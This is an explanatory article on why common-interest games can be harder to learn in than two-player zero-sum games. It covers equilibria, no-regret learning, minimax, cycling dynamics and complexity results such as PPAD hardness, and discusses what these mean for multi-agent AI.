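# Why common-interest games can be harder to learn in than zero-sum games, and what that means for multi-agent AI

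## The games, the claim and five meanings of "harder"

A common-interest game gives all players the same payoff at every outcome. Economists and computer scientists also call it a common-payoff, identical-interest or team game. Its opposite is the two-player zero-sum game, where the two payoffs always add up to zero, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Chess, Go and two-player poker are zero-sum. Two robots that carry a table together and each earn a reward only if the table arrives are playing a common-interest game.

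Some researchers in machine learning, where programs improve through experience instead of following hand-written rules, describe the common-interest case as the more difficult one to learn. Most people would guess the opposite, since the robots have nothing to hide from each other and nothing to fight over. Other researchers teach that it is among the easiest cases. Part of this disagreement is real, but much of it arises because the two groups use "harder" for different tasks.

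### Payoffs, strategies and equilibria

A game consists of players, a list of actions for each player, and a payoff to each player for every combination of actions. With two players, the payoffs fit in a table, or matrix, with a row for each action of the first player and a column for each action of the second. A player who always picks the same action uses a pure strategy, and one who picks at random with fixed probabilities uses a mixed strategy. The set of all possible lists of probabilities, each with no negative entries and a sum of one, is called the simplex. It is a line segment for two actions and a triangle for three.

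If the first player uses the mixed strategy x, the second uses y, and A is the matrix of the first player's payoffs, then the first player's expected payoff is xᵀAy. This is the sum of the entries of A, each weighted by the probability of its row times the probability of its column. Both players try to maximize this sum in a common-interest game, while in a zero-sum game the first player tries to maximize it and the second tries to minimize it.

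A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing alone. Computer scientists often settle for an approximate version, the ε-Nash equilibrium. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) defines this as one where no player can gain more than ε by switching. An equilibrium can be poor for every player and still persist, because reaching a better outcome may require two or more players to change at once.

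A small example has this property. Two players each choose A or B, and the table reads:

| | Second player chooses A | Second player chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses A | 2 | 0 |
| First player chooses B | 0 | 1 |

If both players receive the entry, this is a common-interest game. When both choose A, each earns 2 and neither can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. When both choose B, each earns 1, and a player who switches to A alone earns 0, so this is also an equilibrium, though both players would prefer the first. There is also a mixed equilibrium. Against a partner who chooses A with probability q, A earns 2q on average and B earns 1 − q. These are equal when q is 1/3, so if both players choose A with probability 1/3, neither can gain by changing. They then both choose A one time in nine, both choose B four times in nine, and otherwise earn nothing, for an average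 of 2/9 + 4/9 = 2/3 each. The game therefore has three equilibria, which pay 2, 1 and 2/3.

Now suppose the second player loses whatever the first player gains, which turns the same table into a zero-sum game. No cell is stable any more, because the second player can switch from either diagonal cell to a 0, and the first player can switch from either 0 to a positive entry. The only equilibrium left is the mixed one, which was the worst of the three when the two players were a team. In it, both players choose A with probability 1/3, and the first player gets 2/3 on average.

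Common-interest games are a type of potential game. In a potential game, when one player changes strategy alone, that player's gain equals the change in a single function, the potential, which is the same for all players. A standard example is drivers choosing between congested roads. Lin, Sim and colleagues (2023), in *Quantum Potential Games, Replicator Dynamics, and the Separability Problem*, explain why results for one kind of game apply to the other. Each player's payoff in a potential game is the potential plus a remainder that depends only on what the other players do. The player cannot influence that remainder, so it does not affect the player's decisions. The game therefore has the same Nash equilibria as the common-interest game in which everyone receives the potential, and players who adjust by following the slope of their own payoff take the same path in both.

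The quality of the outcome does not carry over from common-interest games to potential games. In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects each gain by betraying the other, but both end up worse off when both betray. This is a potential game, and its potential is highest where both betray. A proof that learners reach an equilibrium therefore covers both kinds of game, while a proof about how much they earn may cover only one.

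### From zero-sum games to cooperation

For decades, the best-known achievements of game-playing AI were in zero-sum games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists backgammon, chess, Go, two-player poker and the strategy video game StarCraft. Zero-sum competition also proved useful outside games. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), one neural network produces fake images, a second tries to tell them from real ones, and this contest improves the fakes.

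*Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons why two-player zero-sum games appeal to researchers. First, a match against a human expert measures a program's strength unambiguously. Second, the number of possible positions provides a natural order in which to attempt the games. Third, by the minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that secures a fixed value whatever the opponent does, so in principle neither player needs to adapt to the other. Only the third reason bears on whether zero-sum games are easy to learn in, since the first two concern their convenience for research.

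Complaints about the imbalance came early. In MIT Technology Review's *AI Can Beat Us at Poker*, Iyad Rahwan, a professor at MIT, observed that most human interaction is not zero-sum and called this a "blind spot" of ambitious AI research. Hughes and colleagues added that zero-sum games are rare even among randomly generated games. They drew random payoffs for 1,000 games with two players and two actions each, and few came close to a constant sum. This gives little support to common-interest games in particular, which are exactly as rare by the same measure, because inverting one player's random payoffs turns each kind of game into the other. Common-interest games matter in practice because engineers create them by giving every agent in a system the same reward. Dafoe and colleagues add that a machine that fully shares the goals of the person it works for is in a game of pure common interest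 with that person.

Dafoe and colleagues also tried to measure where research attention went. They used keywords such as "chess", "social dilemma" and "coalitional" to sort multi-agent papers into three groups: common interest, conflicting interest, and mixed motives, where the players' interests partly agree and partly clash. Then they looked at how often four fields cited each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (the branch in which programs learn from rewards), around 10–15% of multi-agent citations were to work on conflicting interest. The share was 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research.

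Keywords are a rough proxy, as the paper acknowledges, and even in machine learning most of these citations went to work on something other than pure conflict. Still, misclassification alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap between fields. The gap reflects how much attention researchers paid to these games and doesn't show which are harder. If anything, it hints that zero-sum games are easier, since Dafoe and colleagues suspect that researchers favoured them because they are so tractable.

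By 2020 researchers had begun turning to common-interest games such as Hanabi, a card game in which players see every hand except their own and win or lose together, and Overcooked, a video game about sharing a kitchen. In May 2021 Dafoe and five co-authors made their case in the journal *Nature*. They believe cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021).

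In the middle of this shift, Lin and colleagues described attention as moving from zero-sum games to "the more challenging domain of cooperative settings", where all agents share the same goals. This is the plainest form of the claim, but they make it in half a sentence of their introduction and do not test it. Their experiments include no zero-sum games for comparison, and one of their simple learning rules averaged about 97% of the best possible payoff on small common-interest problems.

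Some statements that seem to support the claim are about a different kind of game. Science (2017) reported that teaching computers to cooperate was "far harder" than training them for chess or checkers, but it was describing games in which a player could profit by not cooperating. Such mixed-motive games are also a focus of cooperative AI research, as the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings* shows. They involve temptation and mistrust, which cannot arise when payoffs are identical. *Learning to Play* (2026) classifies both bridge and the negotiation game Diplomacy as collaboration, although bridge sets one partnership against another and Diplomacy players are rivals who need allies. A result about "cooperation" is therefore evidence about common-interest games only if the players' payoffs were identical.

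### The team as one large agent

*Multi-agent RL Cooperative Case*, a set of course slides by Ron Parr (2024), presents the opposite view. It describes the fully cooperative case as "generally considered one of the easier cases" and places the zero-sum case in the middle in difficulty. The cooperative case is considered easier because the agents can be viewed as a single big agent whose actions are all the combinations of the individual agents' actions.

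The two-option game is almost trivial under this view. The single agent has four actions, AA, AB, BA and BB. It tries each one, finds that the rewards are 2, 0, 0 and 1, and plays AA from then on. For longer tasks, where each action changes the situation for the next, *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) points out that a shared reward gives all agents the same estimate of long-run value. Standard single-agent methods then apply, provided the agents function as one decision maker. The players in a zero-sum game can't be merged this way, because an opponent chooses half of each joint action.

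Research up to the mid-2000s seemed to show that common-interest and zero-sum games were about equally hard to learn in. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006), in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?*, surveyed attempts to extend Q-learning, in which a single agent learns the value of each action from rewards, to several agents. They judged that this work had "fared well" in both zero-sum and common-payoff repeated games, but less well in other games.

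Whether learners do well depends on how success is measured. Most of the results that Shoham and colleagues describe concern convergence to an equilibrium when every agent runs the same learning procedure, and they ask whether researchers should judge learning by convergence or by payoffs. Two learners who settle on B in the two-option game have converged, but they earn half of what they could. The theory was also uneven at the time. Researchers had proved that a version of Q-learning converges in zero-sum games, but one of the best-known studies of common-payoff games contained only a conjecture about its learners.

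*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) goes further and calls the fully cooperative setting "a particularly easy case". But the comparison is with social dilemmas, in which individual and collective interests conflict. Common-interest games could be easier than social dilemmas and still harder than zero-sum games. Only Parr's ranking directly contradicts Lin and colleagues, and it comes with a condition, since he acknowledges in his slides that the "big action space" view "isn't quite right" without full communication.

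### When nobody chooses for the team

The one large agent needs a person or program to pick the joint action. Learning is decentralised when nobody does this, so each agent adjusts its own strategy from its own observations and acts without knowing what the others are about to do. If the players of the two-option game could have read the table and agreed on A beforehand, decentralised play would not have lowered their payoff. There are three common reasons why agents cannot do this.

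In one case, the players don't know the payoff matrix. Lin and colleagues study this case, where each player learns only how changing its own probabilities would change the shared payoff, given what its partner is currently doing. This feedback can be accurate but misleading. If the partner currently chooses A one time in ten, A earns 0.2 on average and B earns 0.9, so the feedback favours B. The partner gets similar feedback and also moves towards B, so each reinforces the other's inferior choice. Shoham and colleagues conclude more generally that when several agents learn together, learning cannot be separated from teaching.

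The number of joint actions is another obstacle. Ten agents with five actions each have 5¹⁰ joint actions, nearly ten million, and each additional agent multiplies that number by five. Letting each agent learn by itself avoids this growth, but then, as Du and colleagues describe, each agent's environment keeps changing as the others learn.

Common-interest games can also be harder because players have private information that is difficult or impossible to communicate. Anagnostides and colleagues give the example of bridge, where partners share a goal but may not tell each other their cards. Such games can be hard even when the rules are fully known. According to Parr, working out the best separate policies for agents who each see part of the situation typically takes exponential time, and exact solutions exist only for problems with a handful of states.

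Designers can partly avoid this problem by training the agents centrally and then letting them act separately. During training, a program with access to all the information sends each agent its corrections. This helps the agents learn, but they still have to act on partial information and may still meet a partner from another laboratory.

### Five questions

"Harder" can refer to any of five tasks, and the comparison with zero-sum games comes out differently from one to the next.

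Finding the best joint plan means finding the strategies that give the team its highest payoff. A single planner with the full payoff table can do this by looking for the largest entry. In a two-player zero-sum game, the corresponding task is to compute a strategy that guarantees the game's value. This requires linear programming, which is efficient but takes more work than finding the largest entry. Common-interest games are therefore easier in this sense, but the advantage can vanish when the table is too large to write down or the agents hold private information.

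Finding any equilibrium is a more modest goal. In the two-option game, both players choosing B counts, as does the mixed equilibrium, which has an expected payoff of 2/3. A common-interest game with finitely many actions always has an equilibrium in pure strategies, because nobody can improve on the joint action with the highest payoff. Some zero-sum games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no pure equilibrium. Even when an equilibrium must exist, it may not be possible to find it quickly if the game has many players. Complexity theorists study how the required computation grows with the size of the game, whoever performs it.

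The speed of separate learning is measured by how many rounds decentralised agents need to play before they come close to an equilibrium. This is different from how hard an equilibrium is to compute. A planner looking at the payoff table may immediately find an equilibrium that two learners, each following its own feedback, take a very long time to reach.

The next meaning concerns the quality of the equilibrium reached, which is the difference between getting 2 and getting 1 in the two-option game. Learners who quickly settle on B have found an equilibrium, but a poor one. Engineers often care most about this quality. Shoham and colleagues remark that when a designer prescribes how every agent learns, the agents have no freedom to deviate. Equilibrium itself then hardly matters, and what matters is the value the team achieves and the resources it uses. Equilibrium quality is not a problem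 in two-player zero-sum games, because all the equilibria of such a game have the same value.

Success with a new partner is a separate test, and agents can pass all the earlier ones and still fail it. Suppose that two pairs train separately on the two-option game, and that one pair settles on A and the other on B. If the pairs then swap one member, both new pairs earn 0, which is less than they would earn at the worst equilibrium. The same swap is harmless in a two-player zero-sum game. Dafoe and colleagues note that the solutions of such games are interchangeable, meaning that one player's strategy from one equilibrium and the other player's strategy from another also form an equilibrium, and that these solutions come with a worst-case guarantee.

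Knowledge of the opponent is still useful despite the guarantee. Someone who plays rock, paper and scissors with equal probability breaks even on average against anybody, but Shoham and colleagues observe that such players do not win tournaments. The winner of a 2005 tournament in Toronto with 495 entrants said he read his competitors' minds.

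## Why two-player zero-sum games are tractable, and where that ends

Suppose the first player in a zero-sum game has to announce a mixed strategy x before the second player replies with y. The second player will choose the reply that leaves the first player with the least, so the best announcement secures max_x min_y xᵀAy. If the second player has to announce first, the first player can get min_y max_x xᵀAy. This amount is at least as large, because the first player now knows the opponent's strategy before choosing. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two amounts are equal, a result called the minimax theorem. The shared amount is the value of the game, and neither player loses anything by announcing an optimal mixed strategy in advance.

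In the zero-sum version of the two-option game, let p be the probability that the first player chooses A. The first player gets 2p on average if the second player chooses A and 1 − p if the second player chooses B, and so is guaranteed the smaller of these amounts even if the second player knows p. Always choosing A guarantees only 0. The guarantee is largest when the two amounts are equal, at p = 1/3, where it is 2/3. Similarly, the second player can hold the first player's average payoff to 2/3 by choosing A with probability q = 1/3. Each player has only one optimal strategy, so the mixed equilibrium described earlier is the only equilibrium.

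The same calculation works for any payoff matrix as a linear programme, which is a problem of maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are v and the first player's probabilities x₁, …, xₘ:

maximize v, subject to x₁A₁ⱼ + … + xₘAₘⱼ ≥ v for every column j, x₁ + … + xₘ = 1, and every xᵢ ≥ 0.

Checking the pure replies is enough, because the payoff from a mixed reply is an average of theirs. The second player's problem is the dual of this programme, and the two have the same optimal value.

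Computers solve linear programmes in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Until recently, the known bounds on the number of arithmetic steps also depended on how many digits the payoffs had. OpenAI removed that dependence in November 2026 with a strongly polynomial algorithm. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, counts finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimization. These results assume a planner who can see the whole payoff table.

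### Why any equilibrium will do

All equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same value. To see why, let u(x, y) be the first player's payoff, and suppose that (x, y) and (x′, y′) are both equilibria. Then u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y), because x is a best reply to y, and u(x′, y) ≥ u(x′, y′), because y′ minimizes the first player's payoff against x′. So u(x, y) ≥ u(x′, y′). Swapping the two equilibria gives the reverse inequality, so their values are equal.

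The minimax theorem also explains why equilibrium strategies are interchangeable. In any equilibrium, the first player's strategy guarantees at least the value of the game against every reply, and the second player's strategy concedes at most that value. If x′ comes from one equilibrium and y from another, both guarantees still hold when x′ is played against y, so neither player can gain by changing strategy. It therefore doesn't matter which equilibrium each player learns. A program trained only against itself can safely play an unfamiliar opponent, provided training brought it close to equilibrium. If training stopped at an ε-Nash equilibrium, the program's strategy guarantees at least the value minus 2ε.

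Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) note in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game also form a convex set, so a blend of two equilibria is another equilibrium. This fails in the common-interest version of the two-option game. Both choosing A and both choosing B are equilibria, but in the blend halfway between them, each player chooses A with probability 1/2 and earns 3/4 on average. Either player could earn 1 by switching to A, so the blend is not an equilibrium.

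### From low regret to equilibrium

Players who learn separately can find an equilibrium without seeing the payoff table or solving a linear programme, as long as each keeps its regret low. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its best single action throughout.

Always choosing the action with the best record so far does not achieve this. An opponent who knows the rule can give the chosen action a payoff of zero in every round, and *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that the same can happen to any rule that does not randomize. (Fictitious play, in which both players best-respond to each other's past average, still leads to equilibrium in zero-sum games, though it can be very slow.) Exponential weights, also called Hedge, is a randomized rule that works. It starts with equal weights on all actions and chooses each action with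 probability proportional to its weight. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by a factor that grows with the payoff the action would have earned. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and h, Hartline bounds the average regret per round by 2h√(ln k / T) after T rounds, whatever the opponent does.

Now let both players keep their regret low. Write xₜ and yₜ for their strategies in round t, and x̄ and ȳ for the averages of these strategies over all T rounds. The two regrets are

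Reg₁ = max_x Σ xᵀAyₜ − Σ xₜᵀAyₜ

Reg₂ = Σ xₜᵀAyₜ − min_y Σ xₜᵀAy

One player's winnings are the other's losses, so the term Σ xₜᵀAyₜ cancels when the two lines are added:

Reg₁ + Reg₂ = T · (max_x xᵀAȳ − min_y x̄ᵀAy)

The bracket is the gap between the highest payoff any strategy could get against ȳ and the lowest payoff x̄ could get. The payoff of x̄ against ȳ lies between the two, so neither player can gain more than the gap by switching. The average strategies are therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε equal to the total regret divided by the number of rounds. In the two-option game, where payoffs span a range of 2, Hedge brings the gap below 0.07 within 10,000 rounds.

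The argument depends on the cancellation, which does not happen when both players receive the same payoff. Suppose both players in the common-interest version choose A in odd rounds and B in even rounds. Each earns 1.5 per round. Against the same partner, always playing A would have earned 1 and always playing B would have earned 0.5, so neither player has any regret. Yet on average each player chooses A half the time and B half the time, and those average strategies are not an equilibrium. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, explain that outside two-player zero-sum games, low regret generally leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of play, such as the alternation between A and B, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action.

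### Poker

The payoff table of two-player poker is far too large to write down, because a pure strategy specifies an action for every situation the player might face. With only ten situations and two choices in each, a player already has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 pure strategies.

The sequence-form linear programme avoids the table. Its unknowns are the probabilities of a player's own sequences of moves, such as "bet, then call", and the ten situations produce only 20 such sequences. The probabilities must be consistent, so if a player holding a king bets with probability 0.6 and must then call or fold when raised, the probabilities of "bet, then call" and "bet, then fold" must add up to 0.6. These constraints are linear, and so is the expected payoff in each player's probabilities. The programme grows in proportion to the game tree, the diagram of all possible lines of play, instead of exponentially.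 The method assumes that players remember their own moves and what they have seen.

Full-scale poker is too large even for this programme. Counterfactual regret minimization instead runs a separate learning rule at each decision point, which covers all the hidden situations that look the same to the player. Each rule compares the available actions by their counterfactual value, the expected payoff if the player had steered towards that point, weighted by the chance that the cards and the opponent's moves would have allowed it. The player's total regret is at most the sum of the positive regrets at the separate points. If the regret per round at every point falls towards zero, the total regret per round does too, and the average strategy approaches an equilibrium. *Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games* (2026) describes the method as the basis of superhuman poker programs.

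### How fast separate learners can get there

Hedge has to cope with any opponent, including one that changes its behaviour unpredictably. But if the opponent also learns gradually, its next strategy will resemble its last one. Optimistic Hedge uses this similarity by counting the latest round twice, the second time as a prediction of the next round (*Optimistic Hedge in General-Sum Games*).

If two players with m and n actions both use optimistic Hedge, their total regret stays below a constant multiple of log(mn) however long they play. After T rounds, the gap of their average strategies is therefore at most a constant multiple of log(mn)/T. By these bounds, making the gap ten times smaller takes about ten times as many rounds with optimistic Hedge and a hundred times as many with ordinary Hedge.

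Tsuchiya (2026), in *Optimal Regret Lower Bounds in Matrix Games*, proves that this rate can't be improved by more than a constant factor when the players have equally many actions. The result holds for every pair of learning rules that compute their mixed strategies without extra randomness, even if each player can see the other's strategies. The proof builds the payoff matrix while the learners run, so that a good action looks the same as other actions. About half of these candidates can remain after each round, so the difficulty lasts for a number of rounds that grows with the logarithm of the number of actions. The resulting game has an equilibrium in pure strategies, so the delay doesn't come from having to find the right mixture.

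Zero-sum games were the first to have such fast rates. Soleymani, Piliouras and Farina (2025), in *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism*, trace them to 2011 work that reduced regret to order log T. General games took longer, partly because each player's own regret matters there. The sum of the regrets is easier to keep low, but a low sum can include one player's large positive regret if another's very negative regret offsets it. In a two-player zero-sum game, the equilibrium argument needs only the sum, which equals T times a gap and so can never be negative.

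Zero-sum games no longer stand out for how quickly learners can reduce their regret. Soleymani and Piliouras give a rule that keeps every player's regret below 96√n(2 + log d) in any finite game with n players, at most d actions each and payoffs between 0 and 1, no matter how many rounds they play. The constant is large, so for two players with two actions each the bound is about 366, which improves on the guarantee for ordinary Hedge only after about 48,000 rounds. The remaining advantage of zero-sum games is that low regret leads to a Nash equilibrium.

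### Averages that settle while play goes in circles

The regret argument concerns average strategies. The strategies that the players are using at any given moment may never settle, and the two-option zero-sum game shows why. Under replicator dynamics, the continuous-time version of Hedge, an action's probability grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the player's average. This gives

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(3q − 1)

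dq/dt = −q(1 − q)(3p − 1)

If p and q both start at 1/2, the first player shifts towards A while the second shifts away from it. Once q falls below 1/3, B becomes the better choice for the first player, who shifts back towards it. Once p has also fallen below 1/3, the second player shifts back towards A, and the cycle repeats.

To see that it never ends, define H(p) = −ln p − 2 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 1/3. Its slope is (3p − 1)/(p(1 − p)), so under the dynamics H(p) changes at the rate (3p − 1)(3q − 1), and H(q) changes at the opposite rate. H(p) + H(q) therefore stays constant. Since this sum is smallest at the equilibrium, players who start elsewhere can't converge to it. If p and q both start at 1/2, p swings between about 0.14 and 0.57 forever.

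The average is still correct. The quantity ln(p/(1 − p)) changes at the rate 3q − 1 and returns to its starting value after each loop, so 3q − 1 must average zero over the loop. The average of q is therefore exactly 1/3, and the same argument works for p. In the common-interest version, the second player's equation has the opposite sign, and from the same starting point both players move to A and stay there.

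Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that this cycling occurs under a large family of continuous-time learning rules, including Hedge, in any two-player zero-sum game with an equilibrium that uses every action. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. If no equilibrium uses every action, the players gradually stop using the actions outside the equilibria and keep moving among the rest. Play converges only if the game has a single equilibrium, in pure strategies. The players' regret per round still falls in proportion to 1/t, so an observer can't tell from low regret alone whether behaviour has settled.

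### How optimistic updates stop the cycling

Plain gradient learners that update in separate steps spiral outwards instead of circling the equilibrium. In the two-option game, the first player's payoff equals 2/3 + 3(p − 1/3)(q − 1/3). Each player's gradient depends only on how far the other player's strategy is from 1/3, so in this zero-sum game each joint step is at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point. A straight step along the tangent of a circle ends outside the circle. *Exponential Convergence of Gradient Methods in Concave Network Zero-sum Games* (Kadan and Fu, 2020) shows that the distance from equilibrium grows exponentially in such games when the strategies are unbounded.

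At each step, ordinary gradient ascent adds η times the current gradient, while optimistic gradient ascent adds 2η times the current gradient and subtracts η times the previous one. This extends the gradient's most recent change one step ahead, so each player responds to where the opponent is heading. In the two-option game, if the players start at a distance of 0.01 from equilibrium with η = 1/6, twenty steps of ordinary gradient ascent take them to a distance of about 0.09, while twenty steps of the optimistic method bring them to about 0.0002.

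Daskalakis and Panageas extended this kind of convergence to optimistic multiplicative weights, which keep the probabilities within the simplex. Their proof required the game to have only one equilibrium. Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, removed that condition by giving each player a small bonus for randomizing. The bonus makes the solution unique, and a smaller bonus brings it closer to a true equilibrium. Each player needs to see only its own payoffs. The number of steps needed to come within ε of equilibrium is roughly proportional to 1/ε and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. Cycling is therefore caused by particular learning rules, not by zero-sum games themselves.

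### A third player

The favourable results do not extend to zero-sum games with three players. Any two-player game can be made into one by adding a player who has no choices to make and whose payoff is the negative of the other two players' total. The original players face the same problem as before. For example, the common-interest version of the two-option game becomes zero-sum but keeps all three of its equilibria, with the same payoffs to the two active players.

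Finding an equilibrium of a three-player zero-sum game is therefore at least as hard as finding one in an arbitrary two-player game. The latter problem is complete for the complexity class PPAD, meaning it is among the hardest in the class. Problems in PPAD always have a solution, but finding it amounts to following a path through an enormous graph, and most researchers believe that the hardest of these problems have no efficient algorithm. Anagnostides and colleagues showed that the same barrier appears in zero-sum contests between two teams of two.

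Some games with many players have a structure that keeps them tractable. In a network zero-sum game, each player chooses one strategy and uses it in separate two-player games against its neighbours, and all payoffs add up to zero. A linear programme still finds an equilibrium when the players have finitely many actions, and Kadan and Fu show that average strategies still converge when players have low regret. The bystander's game is not a network zero-sum game, because the payment depends on the two players' choices together and does not split into separate payments to each.

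Worst-case hardness also does not rule out success in particular games. In 2019 Pluribus, a program built on counterfactual regret minimization, beat professionals at six-player poker, even though the guarantee for two-player zero-sum games did not apply.

### When the payoff is not convex

The methods above work when the payoff is convex-concave, meaning that it never curves downwards in the minimizing player's variables or upwards in the maximizing player's. Payoff tables meet this condition because the expected payoff xᵀAy is linear in each player's probabilities. The condition does not normally hold when the players are neural networks. A generative adversarial network, for example, is a two-player zero-sum game, but its players choose network parameters instead of probabilities over a list of actions. Averaging also stops being useful, because, as Kadan and Fu point out, it makes little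 sense to average network parameters from different stages of training.

*The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization* (Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis, 2020) gives a small example of a zero-sum game with no stable pair of choices. Two players pick numbers x and y between 0 and 1, the first to make (x − y)² small and the second to make it large. No pair is stable because the first player always wants to match y and the second always wants to move away from x. If the first player must announce x first, the best choice is 1/2 and the result is 1/4. If the second player must announce y first, the result is 0, so the two sides of the minimax theorem are no longer equal. Randomizing would restore equality, with y equally likely to be 0 or 1, but training normally produces one network rather than a probability distribution over networks.

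Daskalakis and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a game has even an approximate solution is NP-hard, so an efficient method is very unlikely. They then consider a weaker kind of solution, a point where neither player can gain much by a small move. With a suitable definition of "small", these local solutions always exist, but finding one is PPAD-complete. Their proof used joint constraints, under which one player's choice limits what the other may choose. It therefore did not cover GANs, whose two networks set their parameters independently.

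*The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) shows that finding local solutions is still hard when neither player's constraints depend on the other's choices. Hardness proofs for games often make one player imitate the other, but in a zero-sum game, if one player gains by imitating, the other gains by moving away. Earlier work got around this with joint constraints, which forced the players' variables to stay close. The new proof instead builds two hard problems into a single payoff function. At any local solution, the variables either encode a correct answer to the first problem, which is about logic circuits, or violate one of its rules. A violation can occur only where the two players' variables nearly coincide, and in that case they give an answer to the second problem. An efficient method for finding local solutions would therefore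 solve one of two PPAD-hard problems.

Two later results make the barrier harder to avoid. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) covers methods, including gradient-based training, that learn about the payoff only by querying its value and gradient at chosen points. In the worst case, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of variables, whether or not PPAD problems turn out to be easy. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows PPAD-hardness even when the payoff is only quadratic. These are worst-case results, and GANs have often produced good images despite them, but they offer an explanation for the unstable training that GAN researchers had long reported.

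This barrier doesn't arise when the payoff is concave for the maximizing player, even if it isn't convex for the minimizing player. Known methods then find a local solution in polynomial time at any fixed level of accuracy. Minimizing a single function with no opponent is also manageable. Gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient's size is at most ε, and the number of queries it needs is proportional to 1/ε², however many variables there are.

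Bernasconi and Castiglioni attribute the contrast to the adversarial case having no potential function. Agents with a common payoff are all trying to raise the same function, so each sufficiently small gradient step raises it and progress accumulates. In a contest, one player's step can undo the other's. For neural networks, finding a point where learning stops can therefore be easier under common interest than under conflict, though the team's payoff there may be low.

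## Complexity proofs: a shared payoff as a non-convex optimisation problem

Players with a common payoff all try to maximise the same function. In a two-player game, that function is xᵀAy, where one player chooses x and the other chooses y. The best joint plan is the function's maximum, while an equilibrium is any point where neither player can raise it alone. Complexity theorists have classified the problems of finding each. Their results describe how hard these problems are to compute for someone who knows the whole game, so they bear on the first two meanings of "harder" and only indirectly on learning.

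### Equilibria as stopping points

A KKT point, named after Karush, Kuhn and Tucker, is a point where no small permitted move improves the objective to first order. Gradient ascent that respects the constraints stops at such points. In a common-interest game, the KKT points of the shared payoff are exactly the Nash equilibria.

To see why, let x change by a small amount δ and y by a small amount γ, with both strategies staying in their simplices. The payoff changes by

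δᵀAy + xᵀAγ + δᵀAγ.

The first two terms are the effects of each player changing strategy alone. The last is a product of two small changes, so it is negligible to first order. At a Nash equilibrium neither player can gain alone, so neither of the first two terms is positive and the point is a KKT point. Conversely, at a KKT point, setting γ to zero shows that δᵀAy is not positive for any permitted δ. Since the payoff is linear in x, if a small step towards another strategy x′ doesn't help, neither does a full switch. So the first player is already playing a best reply, and by the same reasoning so is the second. The same argument works for more players, with one first-order term for each.

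The term that drops out, δᵀAγ, is the extra effect of changing together. An equilibrium can be poor because its definition ignores this term.

In the two-option game, let p and q be the probabilities with which the players choose A. The payoff is 3pq − p − q + 1, and its slopes are 3q − 1 in p and 3p − 1 in q. When both players choose A, both slopes equal 2, but neither probability can rise any further. When both choose B, both slopes equal −1, but neither probability can fall any further. Both slopes are zero when p = q = 1/3. These three points are the equilibria found earlier.

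The mixed equilibrium is a saddle point, which means the shared payoff has a minimum there along one line and a maximum along another. The matrix of second derivatives has rows (0, 3) and (3, 0). Its eigenvalues are +3, in the direction where p and q rise together, and −3, in the direction where one rises as the other falls. If both players raise their probability of A from 1/3 by t, the shared payoff is 2/3 + 3t², but if one raises it by t and the other lowers it by t, the payoff is 2/3 − 3t².

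In every common-interest game, the payoff's matrix of second derivatives (its Hessian) has zeros on the diagonal, because the payoff is linear in each player's own probabilities. A matrix's eigenvalues add up to the sum of its diagonal, so here they add up to zero. Unless they are all zero, some are positive and some negative, and the payoff curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. This makes the problem non-convex, so a search can stop at a point that is only locally best. The same function doesn't cause this problem in a zero-sum game, because the minimax theorem only needs the payoff to be linear in each player's variables separately.

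### What independent players cannot reach

The problem is non-convex because the players randomize separately. If a coordinator could instead choose any probabilities for the four outcomes AA, AB, BA and BB, the expected payoff would be twice the probability of AA plus the probability of BB. This payoff is linear in the probabilities, and the permitted probabilities form a convex set, so the coordinator would face a linear programme with the solution "always AA".

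Players who randomize independently can produce only product distributions, in which the probability of each outcome is one player's probability multiplied by the other's. In the two-option game, this means P(AA) × P(BB) = P(AB) × P(BA). The outcomes "always AA" and "always BB" both satisfy this equation. A fair coin toss between them does not, since the left side is 1/4 and the right side is 0, so the players would need to see the same coin to play it. The set of product distributions is therefore not convex, because it leaves out some mixtures of its members.

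These gaps do not lower the best achievable payoff. Chu and Halpern (2018) explain in *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* that the payoff of any randomized plan is an average of the payoffs of deterministic plans, so some deterministic plan does at least as well. Players can carry out a deterministic plan without a shared source of randomness.

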